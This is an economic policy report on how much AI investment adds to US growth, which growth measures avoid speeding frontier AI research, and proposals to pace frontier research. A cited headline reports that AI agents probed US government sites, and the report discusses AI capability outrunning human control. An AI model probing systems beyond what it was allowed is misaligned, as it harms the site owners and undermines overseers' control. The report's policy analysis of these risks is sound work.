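The same data can give several of these answers, depending on what is counted. In *How much is AI contributing to US economic growth?*, an analysis for the bank ING, Knightley (2026) starts with all information-processing equipment, all software and data-centre construction, which together made up 50% of growth over the year to the second quarter of 2026. But information-processing equipment includes photocopiers and medical instruments, and counting only computers and software gives 44%. Subtracting net imports of computers and chips lowers the share to 36%. Knightley settles on about a third because some of the remaining spending isn't for AI.

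The figure of 92% comes from the Harvard economist Jason Furman and covers the first half of 2025, when the rest of the economy hardly grew. It includes all information-processing equipment and software and does not subtract imports. When Carpinelli and colleagues subtract imports, technology's contribution to growth in the first quarter of 2025 falls from more than a full percentage point to almost 0.3 points. They get 0.6 and 0.2 points for the next two quarters. They describe this as around 20% of growth over the nine months, although the share calculated from their rounded quarterly figures is nearer 15%.

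In that first quarter, computer imports rose at an annual rate of 236% as American buyers stocked up ahead of new tariffs. A server in an importer's warehouse counts as inventory until someone installs it. An economist who subtracts all computer imports from computer investment, without counting inventories, therefore understates AI's contribution in a quarter of stockpiling and overstates it later, when companies install what they stored.

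Some estimates for 2025 are lower still. Peerlabs' *Signal Briefing* (2026) reports that Briggs and colleagues at Goldman Sachs put the contribution at about zero after subtracting imports. The consultancy Pantheon found that AI-related sectors supplied 0.3 percentage points of the 2.5% average growth in the first three quarters, according to Fortune (2026). CBS News' *Data centers are unpopular* reports that the consultancy Capital Economics also estimated 0.3 points for 2025 and expects about the same for 2026.

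Part of the gap between these numbers and ING's is real, since they cover different periods and AI investment has kept accelerating. The rest is mostly definition. For 2025, a net contribution of 0.2 to 0.5 points seems reasonable. The first half of 2026 was probably higher, perhaps 0.6 to 0.8. (The CBS article also says that AI spending accounted for roughly 20% of US GDP. It must mean 20% of GDP *growth*, because Carpinelli and colleagues put the investment at about 4% of GDP.)

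The third quarter of 2026 is a good test case because growth was fast and AI investment was booming. BEA's *GDP (Second Estimate) and Corporate Profits, 3rd Quarter 2026* (2026) raised the growth figure from 3.4% to 4.3%. Brown attributes the revision to the AI buildout and software as well as to consumer spending. But BEA also revised imports. Using the new figures, economist Menzie Chinn's Econbrowser post *Accounting for AI Expenditures and Imports, Revised* (2026) found that investment in computers and software added about as much to growth as imports of computers and semiconductors subtracted. By this count, AI contributed almost nothing directly to growth in one of the fastest quarters in years.

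Chinn's result is probably somewhat too low. The imports include chips that end up in cars and appliances, while the investment leaves out the construction of data centres and power stations, which is largely American work. Inventories also rose sharply that quarter. In Econbrowser's *U.S. GDP grows more in Q3* (2026), James Hamilton called them the big difference from the quarter before. If some of those goods were imported servers awaiting installation, they should count towards AI's contribution too. Still, most of the growth clearly came from outside AI. Consumer spending makes up more than two-thirds of the economy and rose at a rate of 4.2%, according to The Standard's *US third-quarter GDP growth revised sharply higher* (2026), so it alone supplied nearly three percentage points of growth.

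### Spending out of stock-market gains

Some of that consumer spending may be a result of AI. The economist Dean Baker notes in National Memo's *Third-Quarter Growth Driven By AI Bubble Still Leaves Economy Vulnerable* that total inflation-adjusted wages had risen by only 0.6% over the year. He thinks richer households are spending because their shares have gone up. Economists call this a wealth effect, and none of the accounting above includes it.

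Knightley estimates how much growth in household wealth has added to consumer spending since ChatGPT came out. In the three and a half years after its release, households' financial assets grew from $109 trillion to $142 trillion. Knightley assumes that people spend 1.5 cents of each extra dollar, a low rate because most of the gains went to the rich, who spend a smaller share of them. That gives about $500 billion in extra spending over the whole period, or $144 billion a year, which is 0.44% of GDP.

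Economists more often treat the 1.5 cents as an amount that people spend every year for as long as they have the extra dollar. Spending would then be $500 billion a year higher by now, or about 1.5% of GDP. That increase would have built up over three and a half years, adding roughly 0.4 percentage points to growth in each year. On Knightley's reading, the extra spending stays at $144 billion a year, so it would have raised growth only once, when it began. If the gains disappeared, the loss would be more than three times as large on the yearly reading as on Knightley's. Both estimates are based on the whole rise in financial assets, some of which would surely have happened without AI.

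In August, Chinn's *“Core GDP” and AI Related Imports and Investment Contribution to GDP* (Econbrowser, 2026) used a different estimate, which attributes about half of the 2% growth in consumption in 2025 to rising wealth. If real household wealth merely stopped rising, consumption growth would fall by about one percentage point and GDP growth by about two-thirds of a point. The loss in GDP growth would be as large as AI investment's contribution in its best quarter, according to the Federal Reserve staff's figures.

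### Income and productivity from using AI

Once a data centre is running, it also produces services to sell. A personal ChatGPT subscription counts as consumption, and a foreign company that rents American computing capacity adds to exports. AI services that a US carmaker buys are an input to its cars, so they don't add to GDP directly. Carpinelli and colleagues calculate that a rack of 72 AI chips costs about $4.5 million to install and about $0.2 million a year to run, and rents for between $6.6 million and $10.1 million a year. Since existing capacity was fully in use, they expect sales of AI services to add about as much to GDP as the investment does. This income would continue if companies stopped building data centres, for as long as customers wanted the services and the chips lasted.

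Higher productivity among AI's users should eventually matter more, but so far it is hard to find. Soto and colleagues note that experiments regularly show people doing particular tasks faster with AI, but productivity in the industries most exposed to AI hasn't clearly risen above its earlier trend. A programmer who writes code 10% faster may still wait just as long for someone to approve it. Gains from earlier general-purpose technologies also took years to appear in the statistics.

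Kshirsagar quotes three scenarios from the Anthropic Institute in which AI raises US GDP in 2030 by 1.6%, 8.3% or 32.4%. Spread over four years, these gains would add about 0.4, 2 or 7 percentage points to annual growth. In the middle scenario, AI would contribute several times what investment contributes today. The highest is close to Matthew Barnett's view that AI will come to drive most economic growth. A limit on frontier research would delay more of this growth if it comes mainly from better models than if it comes mainly from wider use of existing ones. The scenarios, as Kshirsagar reports them, do not separate the two.

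### Whether data centres displace other investment

Everything so far assumes that the rest of the economy would have been the same size without AI, but it might have been larger. One kind of investment can displace others by bidding up interest rates, wages or the price of materials, which is called *crowding out*. Krugman, in *AI Versus Everything Else*, argues that AI investment is now crowding out nearly all other investment. His argument applies only when the economy is close to full employment, as he thinks it is. In a slump, idle workers could build data centres without taking workers away from building homes.

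Interest rates matter much less for AI than for housing because chips wear out or become obsolete quickly. If rates rise from 6% to 7%, the monthly payment goes up by 11% on a 30-year mortgage but by only about 2% on a five-year loan for servers. An AI company that expects large profits will barely notice, while a family on a tight budget may give up on buying a home.

The construction figures fit this account. Fakti's *Artificial intelligence is displacing investment in construction* describes an analysis by the financier Steven Rattner, which found that annual spending on data-centre construction rose by $51 billion between December 2023 and July 2026, while all other private construction fell by $120 billion. Knightley writes that technology spending also appears to have "cannibalised" other business investment, which was lower than a year earlier for six quarters in a row. But even if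 every extra dollar spent on building data centres had displaced a dollar of other construction, that would explain less than half of the fall in other construction. The rest would have to come from AI's demand for capital to buy equipment, or from causes unrelated to AI.

Competition for workers and chips is easier to see. Baker cites widespread reports of businesses that couldn't find construction workers, though he adds that deportations have also reduced the supply. Prices of computers and related equipment rose at an annual rate of 13.1% in the third quarter of 2026, after falling for decades before the boom. Buyers outside the AI industry, such as a clinic replacing its computers, pay those prices too. Data centres are also one reason electricity bills rose by 7% in the first part of 2025, according to Hindustan Times' *How America’s AI boom is squeezing the rest of the economy*.

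Housing investment fell at a rate of 3.3% in the third quarter, and news reports give two explanations. Rainey (2026), in *US Economic Growth Jumps on Massive AI Investment*, writes that data centres crowded out home building, whereas Boston 25 News' *US economy grows at brisk 3.4% pace in third quarter* (2026) attributes the fall to high mortgage rates. Both could be right if AI companies' borrowing raised mortgage rates. Krugman thinks the AI boom is the main cause of higher long-term interest rates. Baker calls a similar view generally accepted but isn't sure he agrees, since investors may expect the Federal Reserve to keep its own rates higher. Inflation was 3.8% in October, which would be enough to explain that expectation.

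The timing of the fall in housing is evidence against AI as its main cause. Mortgage rates rose by more than a percentage point over the year, but mostly in the two months before Baker wrote at the end of October, and housing had already fallen in six of the previous seven quarters. For much of that time, the big technology companies borrowed little and paid for most of their data centres out of earnings. Homes had also become very expensive after the pandemic. The drop in factory building partly reflects the end of a subsidy programme for chip plants. AI has probably made a weak housing market weaker, especially since the summer, but nobody seems to have a good estimate of how much.

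Even modest crowding out would substantially reduce AI's net contribution to GDP. Only $32.5 million of the $100 million data centre was American production. Home builders use mostly domestic labour and materials, so if the project displaced $20 million of home building, GDP would rise by only slightly more than $12.5 million.

### What a fall in AI investment would cost

AI's share of growth measures how much growth would be lost if AI investment stayed level, not if it fell. If AI supplied 0.73 points of 2.1% growth, then growth would have been about 1.4% with level investment. Falling investment would have subtracted from that 1.4%, and if investment had stopped, its whole amount would have been subtracted at once.

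The direct loss is easy to estimate roughly. CBS News reports a forecast by Capital Economics that the largest data-centre owners will spend around $800 billion in 2026 and $1 trillion in 2027. Suppose about a third of this is American production, as in the data-centre example, and US GDP is $32 trillion. The table shows how different changes in spending would affect growth in 2027, and how far growth would fall short of the forecast.

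| Change in AI investment in 2027 | Direct effect on GDP growth | Shortfall from forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Rises 25%, as forecast | +0.2 points | none |
| Stays level | 0 | 0.2 points |
| Falls 10% | −0.1 points | 0.3 points |
| Falls by half | −0.4 points | 0.6 points |
| Stops | −0.8 points | 1.0 points |

Capital Economics also estimates about 0.1 points for a 10% fall. The table is still only a rough guide to the size of the effect, because these companies build partly abroad, Amazon spends heavily on warehouses, and the table omits smaller AI investors and most software.

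Stock market losses could easily exceed the direct losses. On Chinn's figures, a year without growth in household wealth would reduce economic growth about as much as halving AI investment. Stephen Brown of Capital Economics told CBS News that lower consumption could be the greatest drag if AI investment slows. If AI investment halved and wealth stayed flat, growth would be about 1.3 percentage points lower for a year, enough to slow an economy growing at 2.2%, as the United States did in the second quarter of 2026, to about 0.9%. A stock market crash would be worse. If it wiped out the whole gain since ChatGPT's release, spending would eventually fall by about 1.5% of GDP, on the yearly reading of Knightley's figures.

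Some of the lost growth would come back. If AI companies borrowed less and bought less electricity, interest rates and energy prices would probably fall. The Federal Reserve could cut rates further, with plenty of room to do so while they are high. Electricians who now wire data centres could wire flats instead. But the losses would come first, because a developer needs land and permits before hiring anyone. The rest of the economy would regain more if AI had been crowding out more of its activity.

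How much a particular measure reduces growth depends on how it affects investment. A ban on new data centres would cut construction directly. A limit on frontier research might leave most of the spending in place if companies could sell the freed compute to customers. Even then, share prices might fall, because they partly reflect the profits investors expect from future models.

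## Choosing growth measures that add little to AI research

AI-neutral growth measures are harder to find than one might expect, because some popular growth policies seem to help AI companies a lot. *Is There a Valley of Bad Civilizational Adequacy?*, a forum post from early 2022, names three: admitting more skilled immigrants, building cheaper and denser housing around San Francisco, and generating far more nuclear and renewable power. The post reasons that people who fear AI should stop supporting such policies and perhaps oppose them, though its author finds this conclusion very distasteful. It also notes that the conclusion might be wrong, because the policies might bring advanced AI forward by too little to matter, or advanced AI might arrive before any reform has had time to work. The post doesn't estimate how much sooner AI would arrive or how long the reforms would take to work.

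### How growth reaches AI companies

Growth increases savings, some of which go into AI companies. This mattered little while the big technology companies could pay for their data centres out of earnings, but it matters more now. *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026), by the research group Epoch AI, projects that AI investment will approach $1 trillion in 2026, almost 1% of world output. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* (2026) shows capital spending at Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle on course to overtake their operating cash flow in the third quarter. A company that spends more than its operating cash flow has to borrow, sell shares or draw on its reserves. Tax cuts on saving and investment, which economists often recommend for growth, therefore probably help AI more than they did two years ago.

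Richer customers can also buy more AI services, and AI companies spend much of their revenue on compute. But general economic growth explains little of the rise in this revenue. Anthropic's annualised revenue rose from $9 billion to $30 billion in the first quarter of 2026, according to Epoch AI, while the US economy grew by little more than half a percent. If customers had been 1% richer and spent 1% more, that would have added $0.3 billion. A programme that taught small firms to use AI would probably add more revenue than a good year of economic growth does.

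Growth also pays for the schools and universities that train researchers, but this takes decades. AI companies compete for a small number of people to whom they already offer very high pay. A visa can bring in one such researcher within months.

Because AI shares inputs with the rest of the economy, growth elsewhere can either help or hinder it. A new power station lowers costs for the data centres on its grid, but a new aluminium smelter on the same grid raises them. Where the supply of electricity or electricians can't rise quickly, growth in other industries leaves less of it for AI.

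### A 1% larger economy, measured in days

This section estimates how much sooner AI companies would have a given amount of compute if the whole economy were slightly larger. The arithmetic is original to this report and doesn't come from any of the cited sources. It assumes that AI investment rises one for one with GDP and that each extra dollar buys compute at the usual price.

If compute doubles every six months, it grows by 1% in a little under three days. An economy that is 1% larger, and has 1% more compute, reaches any given level earlier by that much:

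days gained = doubling time in days × log₂(1.01) = 183 × 0.0144 ≈ 2.6

An extra percentage point of growth every year for ten years makes the economy about 10.5% larger, which brings a given level of compute forward by about 26 days. After two years of faster growth, compute reaches a given level only five days sooner.

Six months is a round figure. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026, updated in November) gives two doubling times that could replace it. The total computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter doubles every nine months, and the compute used to train a frontier language model has doubled every 5.2 months since 2020.

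| What doubles | Doubling time | Gain from a 1% larger economy | Gain from an extra point of growth for ten years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compute for training a frontier model | 5.2 months | 2.3 days | 23 days |
| Compute, as a round figure | 6 months | 2.6 days | 26 days |
| Computing power of AI chips sold per quarter | 9 months | 3.9 days | 39 days |
| Compute, if growth slows a great deal | 24 months | 10.5 days | 105 days |

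The nine-month figure suits the question best because it measures what all the money buys. Training compute has grown faster partly because companies have lengthened training runs, which doesn't require a richer economy. Epoch AI expects runs to reach their most economical length, about nine months, around 2027. Without longer runs, training compute would double roughly every six and a half months.

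A decade of markedly faster growth would bring AI forward by perhaps 39 days. A single 39-day delay to frontier research at some point in the decade would cancel that out. That seems a far smaller sacrifice than giving up a tenth of national income for the same effect.

The one-for-one assumption probably overstates the effect at present. Epoch AI estimates that the five developers with the most compute together had less than half of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025. OpenAI and Anthropic have been growing by taking a larger share, and a 1% bigger economy makes little difference to a company that quadruples its compute every year. Extra money may also buy few extra chips, because when supply is tight, some of it just raises prices. Tight supply raised the hourly price of using an AI chip by about 30% in the first months of 2026. On the other hand, investors might increase AI investment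 more than proportionally when the economy does well. If AI investment rose by 3% for each 1% increase in GDP, the four days would become about twelve.

The head start also gets longer as compute growth slows. Epoch AI calculates that once the leading developers can't take a larger share of the world's compute, they could keep quadrupling their own compute only if AI investment more than doubled every year. Even if AI investment kept growing at its recent rate of 70% a year, it would go from 1% of today's world output to 10% in a little over four years. At some point during that growth, the size of the economy would start to limit AI spending. Epoch AI already sees some evidence that growth in chip sales is slowing further, but it isn't statistically significant.

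The calculation fails for a policy that changes AI investment by much more, or much less, than it changes output. Suppose faster permits for data centres let companies install 10% more AI compute, which equals 38 days of growth in compute at a nine-month doubling time. The extra investment would be about $100 billion. If all of it happened in the United States and a third counted towards GDP, as in the earlier data-centre example, US output would rise by about 0.1%. A 0.1% rise spread evenly across the economy would have added only 0.4 days of growth in compute. Per dollar of output, the permits would therefore speed up AI about a hundred times as much as ordinary growth does. Later sales of AI services might double the gain in output, which would cut the ratio to about fifty.

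### What AI research is short of

The difference is so large because a permit can remove the one thing holding a project up. A data centre needs chips, power and a building, and none of these can replace another. Suppose chipmakers produce enough AI chips in a year to draw 30 gigawatts, while electricity grids can connect 35. Another 5 gigawatts of power would add nothing to the world's compute, whereas 10% more chips would add 10%. If the grids could connect only 25 gigawatts, extra chips would sit in warehouses and extra power would add a lot of compute.

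This suggests judging a growth measure by whether it increases the supply of an input that AI research is short of. How much output the measure adds hardly matters, at least for gains of a few percent. In 2026 the scarce inputs seem to be advanced chips, grid connections, building permits in some places, and the few thousand people at most who know how to improve frontier models. Capital may be becoming scarce too. Measures that add haircuts, restaurant meals or farm workers don't supply any of these inputs.

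### Housing

The claimed gains from housing reform are among the largest and most disputed of any domestic policy. *Housing Constraints and Spatial Misallocation* (Hsieh and Moretti, 2019) modelled 220 US metropolitan areas and estimated that building restrictions in places like New York and San Francisco had lowered US growth by 36% between 1964 and 2009. The restrictions limited how many workers could live where they would have been most productive.

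Hsieh and Moretti wrote in the article that looser housing rules in New York, San Francisco and San Jose would have made GDP 3.7% higher in 2009, or 8.9% higher if people could move freely. In 2021 the economist Bryan Caplan pointed out, in *Hsieh-Moretti on Housing Regulation*, that the article's own tables implied larger gains, and Hsieh and Moretti agreed. Growth of 1.08% a year instead of 0.795%, kept up for 45 years, makes GDP about 14% higher. With free movement, the gain is 36%.

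A later critique pointed in the opposite direction and was much more damaging. Greaney (2026), in *Housing Constraints and Spatial Misallocation*, a comment on the article of the same name, tried to reproduce the result and found that looser rules would have lowered output. The published result differed because the original computer code contained errors. The model's results also depended on the unit used to count people, which should make no difference. After changing the model to fix this, Greaney found a gain, but only about a hundredth of the published 3.7%.

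Hsieh disputes this in a referee report that Caplan posted as *Hsieh Replies to Greaney*. The same page includes a rough check that doesn't require a model. If 5% of Americans moved to places where they earned 5% more, GDP would rise by 0.25%, about ten times Greaney's figure.

Duranton and Puga (2023), in *Urban Growth and Its Aggregate Implications*, used a different model, in which a growing city makes its workers more productive but also brings longer commutes and more congestion. They estimated that if seven large, tightly restricted US cities had issued many more housing permits from 1980 to 2010, output per person would have been 7.95% higher. Average consumption would have risen by only 2.16%, because big cities are expensive to live in. Spread over thirty years, these gains are about a quarter of a percentage point a year for output and less than a tenth for consumption.

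Even this may be too optimistic. The Mercatus Center's *New Urban Econ Research Shows the Macroeconomic Benefits of Big Cities*, which discusses an earlier draft, objects that both models treat workers as alike. Silicon Valley attracts unusually productive people, and the next few million arrivals would probably be less productive. *Supply Constraints Do Not Explain House Price and Quantity Growth* (Louie, Mondragon and Wieland, 2025) finds that between 2000 and 2020, rising incomes in a US city led to the same growth in house prices and in the number of homes whether or not the city's housing supply looked constrained. If that is right, looser rules might not make homes cheaper, and few people would move because of them. A gain of 0.25% to 2% of GDP over a few decades seems a fair guess, but an uncertain one.

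Most of the gain would occur far from AI companies. In Duranton and Puga's simulation, the seven cities gain about 18 million residents, of whom 2.5 million go to the San Francisco area and only 28,000 to Seattle. A reform that left out both areas would keep 86% of the extra residents, and probably a similar share of the extra output.

### Occupational licensing

About a fifth of workers in the United States, and a similar share in Australia, need a licence or other formal qualification to do their job. Kleiner and Vorotnikov (2018), in a report for the Institute for Justice, a law firm that campaigns against such rules, estimate that US licensing costs $6.2 to $7.1 billion a year in lost output. Their broader estimate, which includes resources that licensing diverts from better uses, is $184 to $197 billion. US GDP was then about $20 trillion, so the narrow estimate is 0.03% of GDP and the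 broad one a little under 1%.

Licensing also has benefits. Kleiner and Soltas (2023), in *A Welfare Analysis of Occupational Licensing in U.S. States*, find that customers value licensed work more highly, which makes up for 80% of the higher prices they pay. They still find a net loss, averaging 12% of the total benefit that workers and customers get from an occupation. In some jobs, licensing may not bring these benefits. Hall, Hicks and colleagues (2026), in *Occupational Licensing of Uber Drivers*, compared licensed and unlicensed drivers around New York and in Houston and found no consistent evidence that passengers did better with licensed ones.

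These are mostly one-off losses. The Reserve Bank of Australia's *Examining the Macroeconomic Costs of Occupational Entry Regulations* (2024) suggests that strict entry rules may also have a lasting effect on growth, because the most productive firms expand more slowly in industries that have them. The size of this effect is unknown. Hartley and Kleiner (2026) write in *Analyzing Occupational Licensing Across Nations* that researchers would need repeated surveys in more countries to learn how licensing affects long-run growth.

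Training a neural network doesn't require a licence, so making it easier to become a hairdresser or taxi driver helps AI research only through general prosperity. At the top of the range, a 1% gain in prosperity would be worth four days of AI research. Making it easier to become an electrician would help more directly, because data centres need many electricians.

### Trade and migration

The effect of freer trade on AI research depends on which goods become cheaper. Michael Clemens's *Economics and Emigration* (2011), a survey of earlier economic models, puts the gain from removing all policy barriers to trade at no more than a few percent of world output. The new US tariffs of 2025 have probably increased the potential gain. Figures for total output hide local losses, and critics of freer trade point to towns that lost their factories and took decades to recover. Cheaper shoes and sugar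 do very little for AI, but cheaper servers would help it more, since imported equipment made up about two-thirds of the cost of the data centre in the earlier example. Removing a 10% tariff on that equipment would let the same budget buy about 6.5% more compute, worth 25 days if the chips were available.

Clemens's main subject is migration, where the estimates are far larger. In models of a world without barriers to migration, output often rises by 50% to 150%, because the same person produces several times as much in a rich country as in a poor one. George Borjas and other critics reply that so many migrants might bring some of the habits and institutions that keep their home countries poor, which would erase much of the gain. No country is considering open borders. A more realistic programme might admit a million more workers a year to the United States. If each produced $20,000 a year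 more than at home, the gain after ten years would be $200 billion a year, or about 0.6% of US GDP, and most of it would go to the migrants.

Migrant farm workers, cooks and carers add almost nothing to AI research. Builders add something, because employers have struggled to find enough of them for data centres and homes. Over a generation, migration adds more to AI research, because some migrants' children will become engineers.

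### The poorest countries and medical trials

Growth in the poorest countries is the clearest case of growth that barely affects AI companies. The countries that the World Bank classes as low-income produce less than 1% of world output. If all their economies doubled, and AI investment rose in proportion to world output, AI companies would reach a given level of compute less than four days earlier. The true effect would be much smaller, because few people in these countries buy AI services or shares in AI companies. For families there, doubling their income could mean enough food and a school place for each child.

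Disease control is one way to pursue this growth, though economists disagree about how much it produces. Gallup and Sachs (2001), in *The Economic Burden of Malaria*, found that countries with severe malaria grew 1.3 percentage points a year more slowly than others, after allowing for several other differences. Part of that gap may be due to things they couldn't measure, such as weak government. Acemoglu and Johnson (2007), in *Disease and Development*, found that as modern medicine spread from the 1940s, longer lives led to larger populations but no clear rise in income per person. Disease control is worthwhile either way because it saves lives.

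This growth doesn't stay separate from AI forever either. In 1980 China was one of the world's poorest countries, and now it has the second-largest AI industry. But that took about forty years, and people who worry about AI mostly worry about a much shorter period.

Faster medical trials would also help many people while doing little for AI. Most of the benefit is longer and healthier life, which GDP barely counts. *The Value of Health and Longevity* (Murphy and Topel, 2006) estimates that a lasting 1% fall in US cancer deaths would be worth nearly $500 billion to Americans. It doesn't estimate the contribution faster trials would make to such a fall, and looser rules could also let through ineffective or harmful drugs. Trials need patients, nurses and hospital beds, and shortages of these don't hold back AI companies. Faster trials could still help AI companies by raising demand for their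 products. If AI systems can suggest promising drugs faster than hospitals can test them, faster testing makes the suggestions more valuable, and drug companies will pay more for them. This would mostly support specialised models for biology, but it could become important if frontier models took over drug discovery.

### Measures that feed AI directly

Although everyone uses electricity, data centres could take most of any new US supply. The Institute for Progress (IFP) cites a projection that they could use 9% to 17% of US electricity by 2030, up from 4% to 5% in 2024. US electricity demand was flat for two decades before the AI boom, so other uses may grow slowly. If they grow by 5% while data centres go from 4.5% of the total to 13%, data centres would take nearly 70% of the additional electricity. IFP recommends more power as a way to extend America's lead in AI.

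New power lines take about ten years to plan, permit and build, so grid reforms would do little for the AI models of the next few years. Easing permits for data centres would have an effect sooner, because even the largest sites take only about two years to build. The added compute would also mean more research, since leading AI companies now use more of their compute to develop new models than to serve customers, according to IFP.

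How much a chip factory subsidy speeds up AI research depends on which chips the factory makes. A factory that makes simple chips for cars and washing machines has little effect on AI research, while one that makes the most advanced processors increases the supply of perhaps its scarcest input, though only after several years of construction. A tax credit for all research gives a good deal of money to Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft, which are among the biggest spenders on research in the United States. A legislature could exclude the cost of training frontier models and keep the credit for drug companies and carmakers. The tax authority would then have to decide which of a technology company's engineers work on such models, and the company would have a strong incentive to say that they do other work.

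Visas for AI researchers help a company hire people it can't easily find at home. They add less to AI research worldwide than to the company's own research, because someone who can't move to California may do similar work in Toronto or Beijing. Some of the researchers would also work on safety. *Is There a Valley of Bad Civilizational Adequacy?* says this is a more plausible defence of immigration and housing than of cheap energy, because the many large experiments that cheap energy supports mostly make AI more capable.

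### Housing near AI companies

The effect of building more homes in San Francisco on AI research is harder to judge than that of any of these measures. Cheaper homes would mostly make it easier to hire junior staff and employees of small start-ups. They would help much less with hiring the researchers AI companies compete hardest for, who can afford to live almost anywhere. Very few of the 2.5 million extra residents in Duranton and Puga's simulation would do frontier research.

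Home building also competes with data centres for builders. The building makes up only a fifth to a quarter of a data centre's cost, so if a housing boom raised construction costs by 10%, the whole data centre would cost 2% to 2.5% more. With a fixed budget, companies would reach a given level of compute eight to ten days later. That delay would outweigh the four days gained from a 1% larger economy.

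But relying on this would be a mistake. The largest data centres are in places like Memphis and rural Indiana, so hiring a plumber in Oakland doesn't compete with them much for workers. A nationwide building boom would have more effect, but AI companies can usually pay more than home builders, so the homes might be delayed instead. Both effects of building in San Francisco are probably small, and it isn't clear which is larger, but the benefit to people who want to live there is much clearer.

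### A ranking

The order below is a judgment about how much good each measure would do for each day it brings AI forward. It gives extra weight to gains for poor people.

| Rank | Measure | Estimated gain | Effect on frontier AI research | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Disease control and growth in the poorest countries | Large for the people there, under 1% of world output even if their economies doubled | Near zero for decades | High on AI, medium on growth |
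| 2 | Migration outside technology | About 0.6% of US GDP after ten years of a million extra workers a year | Slight, mainly through construction | Medium on both |
| 3 | Faster medical trials | Mostly longer lives, which GDP barely counts | Slight, through demand for AI in drug research | Medium on AI, low on the size of the gain |
| 4 | Housing away from AI companies | Perhaps 0.25% to 2% of GDP over decades; published estimates run from almost nothing to 36% | Slight | Medium on AI, low on growth |
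| 5 | Easier licensing, except for electricians | 0.03% to nearly 1% of GDP | Near zero | High on AI, low on growth |
| 6 | Lower tariffs on consumer goods | Part of a gain of at most a few percent | Slight | Medium on both |
| 7 | Housing near AI companies | About a seventh of the gain from housing reform in the seven cities | Small, direction unclear | Low on both |
| 8 | More electricity for everyone | Broad, no good estimate | Up, mostly after several years | Medium on AI, low on growth |
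| 9 | Tax breaks for all research | No good estimate | Up, more so as AI companies run short of cash | Low on both |
| 10 | Visas for AI researchers | Small outside AI | Up, partly by moving research between countries | Medium on AI, low on growth |
| 11 | Subsidies for advanced chip factories | No good estimate | Up strongly, after several years | Medium on AI, low on growth |
| 12 | Faster permits for data centres | About 0.1% of US GDP for 10% more compute | Up strongly, by about 38 days for 10% more compute | High on direction, medium on size |

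## Limiting frontier research while leaving AI in use

None of the growth measures in that ranking slows AI research; the best of them only avoid speeding it up. Slowing research requires a restriction, and the most selective one covers only the work that makes models stronger. Hospitals and banks could keep using the models they already have. If chips no longer needed for research were used to serve customers, the rest of the economy might even gain at first. Several detailed proposals for such a restriction appeared in the summer of 2026, after employees of AI companies asked for the means to carry one out.

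### What "Pacing the Frontier" asked for

In a statement published on 28 July 2026, these employees wrote that the leading companies may be close to automating AI research, that capability could then rise faster than anyone can understand or control, and that society may need the option to gain time. Competition discourages any company or country from slowing down alone, and nobody has the technical and political tools to slow everyone together, so the signatories asked the US government to help build those tools.

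The lab employees who signed the open letter did not ask anyone to slow down yet. The blogger thezvi, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, argues that this allowed people with very different views to sign. Dean Ball of OpenAI signed without knowing whether or when a slowdown would be necessary, because failing to plan for one seemed negligent to him. Leo Gao, also of OpenAI, signed because he believes humanity has to coordinate a slowdown to survive. The letter doesn't define pacing in more detail, and it sets no threshold, compute limit or date.

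Support was uneven across the industry. According to figures that thezvi reproduces, about 10% of Anthropic's staff had signed by the first evening, compared with 3% at OpenAI and 2% at Google and its AI laboratory DeepMind. Anthropic and OpenAI also endorsed the statement as companies. Axios reported that Altman told reporters OpenAI had helped shape the wording. This may be one reason the statement puts no obligation on the companies.

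Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which has long warned about superintelligence, found the statement too soft. It mentions security measures and oversight as uses for the extra time, but Soares thinks both would be futile once AI systems improve themselves in earnest. If he is right, tools for pacing research are useful mainly if they can also stop it altogether.

The US government has shown little interest in using such tools. In September, President Trump agreed with China's President Xi to share information on AI dangers but told reporters that the United States would not be "putting on brakes", according to Boston 25 News' *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites*.

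### Thresholds and a shift of resources

The Institute for Progress (IFP) defined pacing in August. Experts would first work out which kinds of automated AI research could cause severe harm and set thresholds for them. The government would step in only after a company crossed a threshold, giving it incentives to move chips and researchers out of the dangerous work. They could go into diffusion, by serving customers and developing applications such as AlphaFold, DeepMind's system for predicting protein shapes. Or they could go into making AI research safer and society harder to harm.

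IFP proposes that any measure taken in the near term should meet five criteria:

1. It targets only AI development that could lead to serious and irreversible harm.
2. It slows the diffusion of existing AI as little as possible, and ideally speeds it up.
3. It costs little, or brings clear benefits, even if automated AI research and its dangers turn out to be unlikely.
4. It doesn't systematically put more cautious companies and countries at a disadvantage.
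5. It doesn't create a regulator that someone is likely to misuse, for example to concentrate power in a few companies.

A general ban on new data centres fails the second of these, because it withholds chips from hospitals as well as researchers. IFP fears that politicians will adopt measures like this in a panic if nobody has prepared anything better.

The proposal would probably not slow AI below its present speed. IFP imagines automated research producing daily or weekly jumps in capability, each as large as the one that came with Anthropic's Claude Mythos models. Preventing that would still allow much faster progress than today's. Economic growth could therefore be higher than it is now but lower than it would have been without the limit. People who think AI is already advancing too fast would want lower thresholds than IFP seems to have in mind.

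It was also unclear in August whether automation had begun to speed up progress. Anthropic's tests suggested that capability had improved faster with its Mythos models, while Epoch AI's independent index showed no recent acceleration. IFP wants the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the US government's body for evaluating AI, to write guidelines in advance on thresholds, human oversight, and ways to reassign people and compute while keeping the companies commercially viable. It does not argue that the present degree of automation justifies moving those resources.

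Compute is probably easier to reassign than people. A specialist in training methods may be of little use to a hospital, and could leave for a company abroad that still does the restricted work.

### Four rules for limiting research

The AI Futures Project, the forecasting group whose estimates of catastrophic risk appeared earlier, published more concrete rules about a week after the statement. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* sets out four options, which it calls tentative:

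| Option | Example | What auditors would check |
|---|---|---|
| Pause | All compute serves outside customers | That no compute trains or improves models |
| Minimum compute shares | 70% for outside customers, 25% for published safety research | How each company divides its compute |
| Lag | AI research may use only models that finished training at least nine months ago | Which models do AI research |
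| Risk cap | Each company may cause at most about a 1% chance of catastrophe per month | The risk itself, as outside assessors judge it |

The group suggests starting with the simplest option and moving to better but harder ones, using either compute shares or the lag but not both. It thinks the US government could impose a pause with almost no preparation. Companies could get around part of the pause by generating training data beforehand, and their staff could still make existing models cheaper to run, but they could not train new frontier models.

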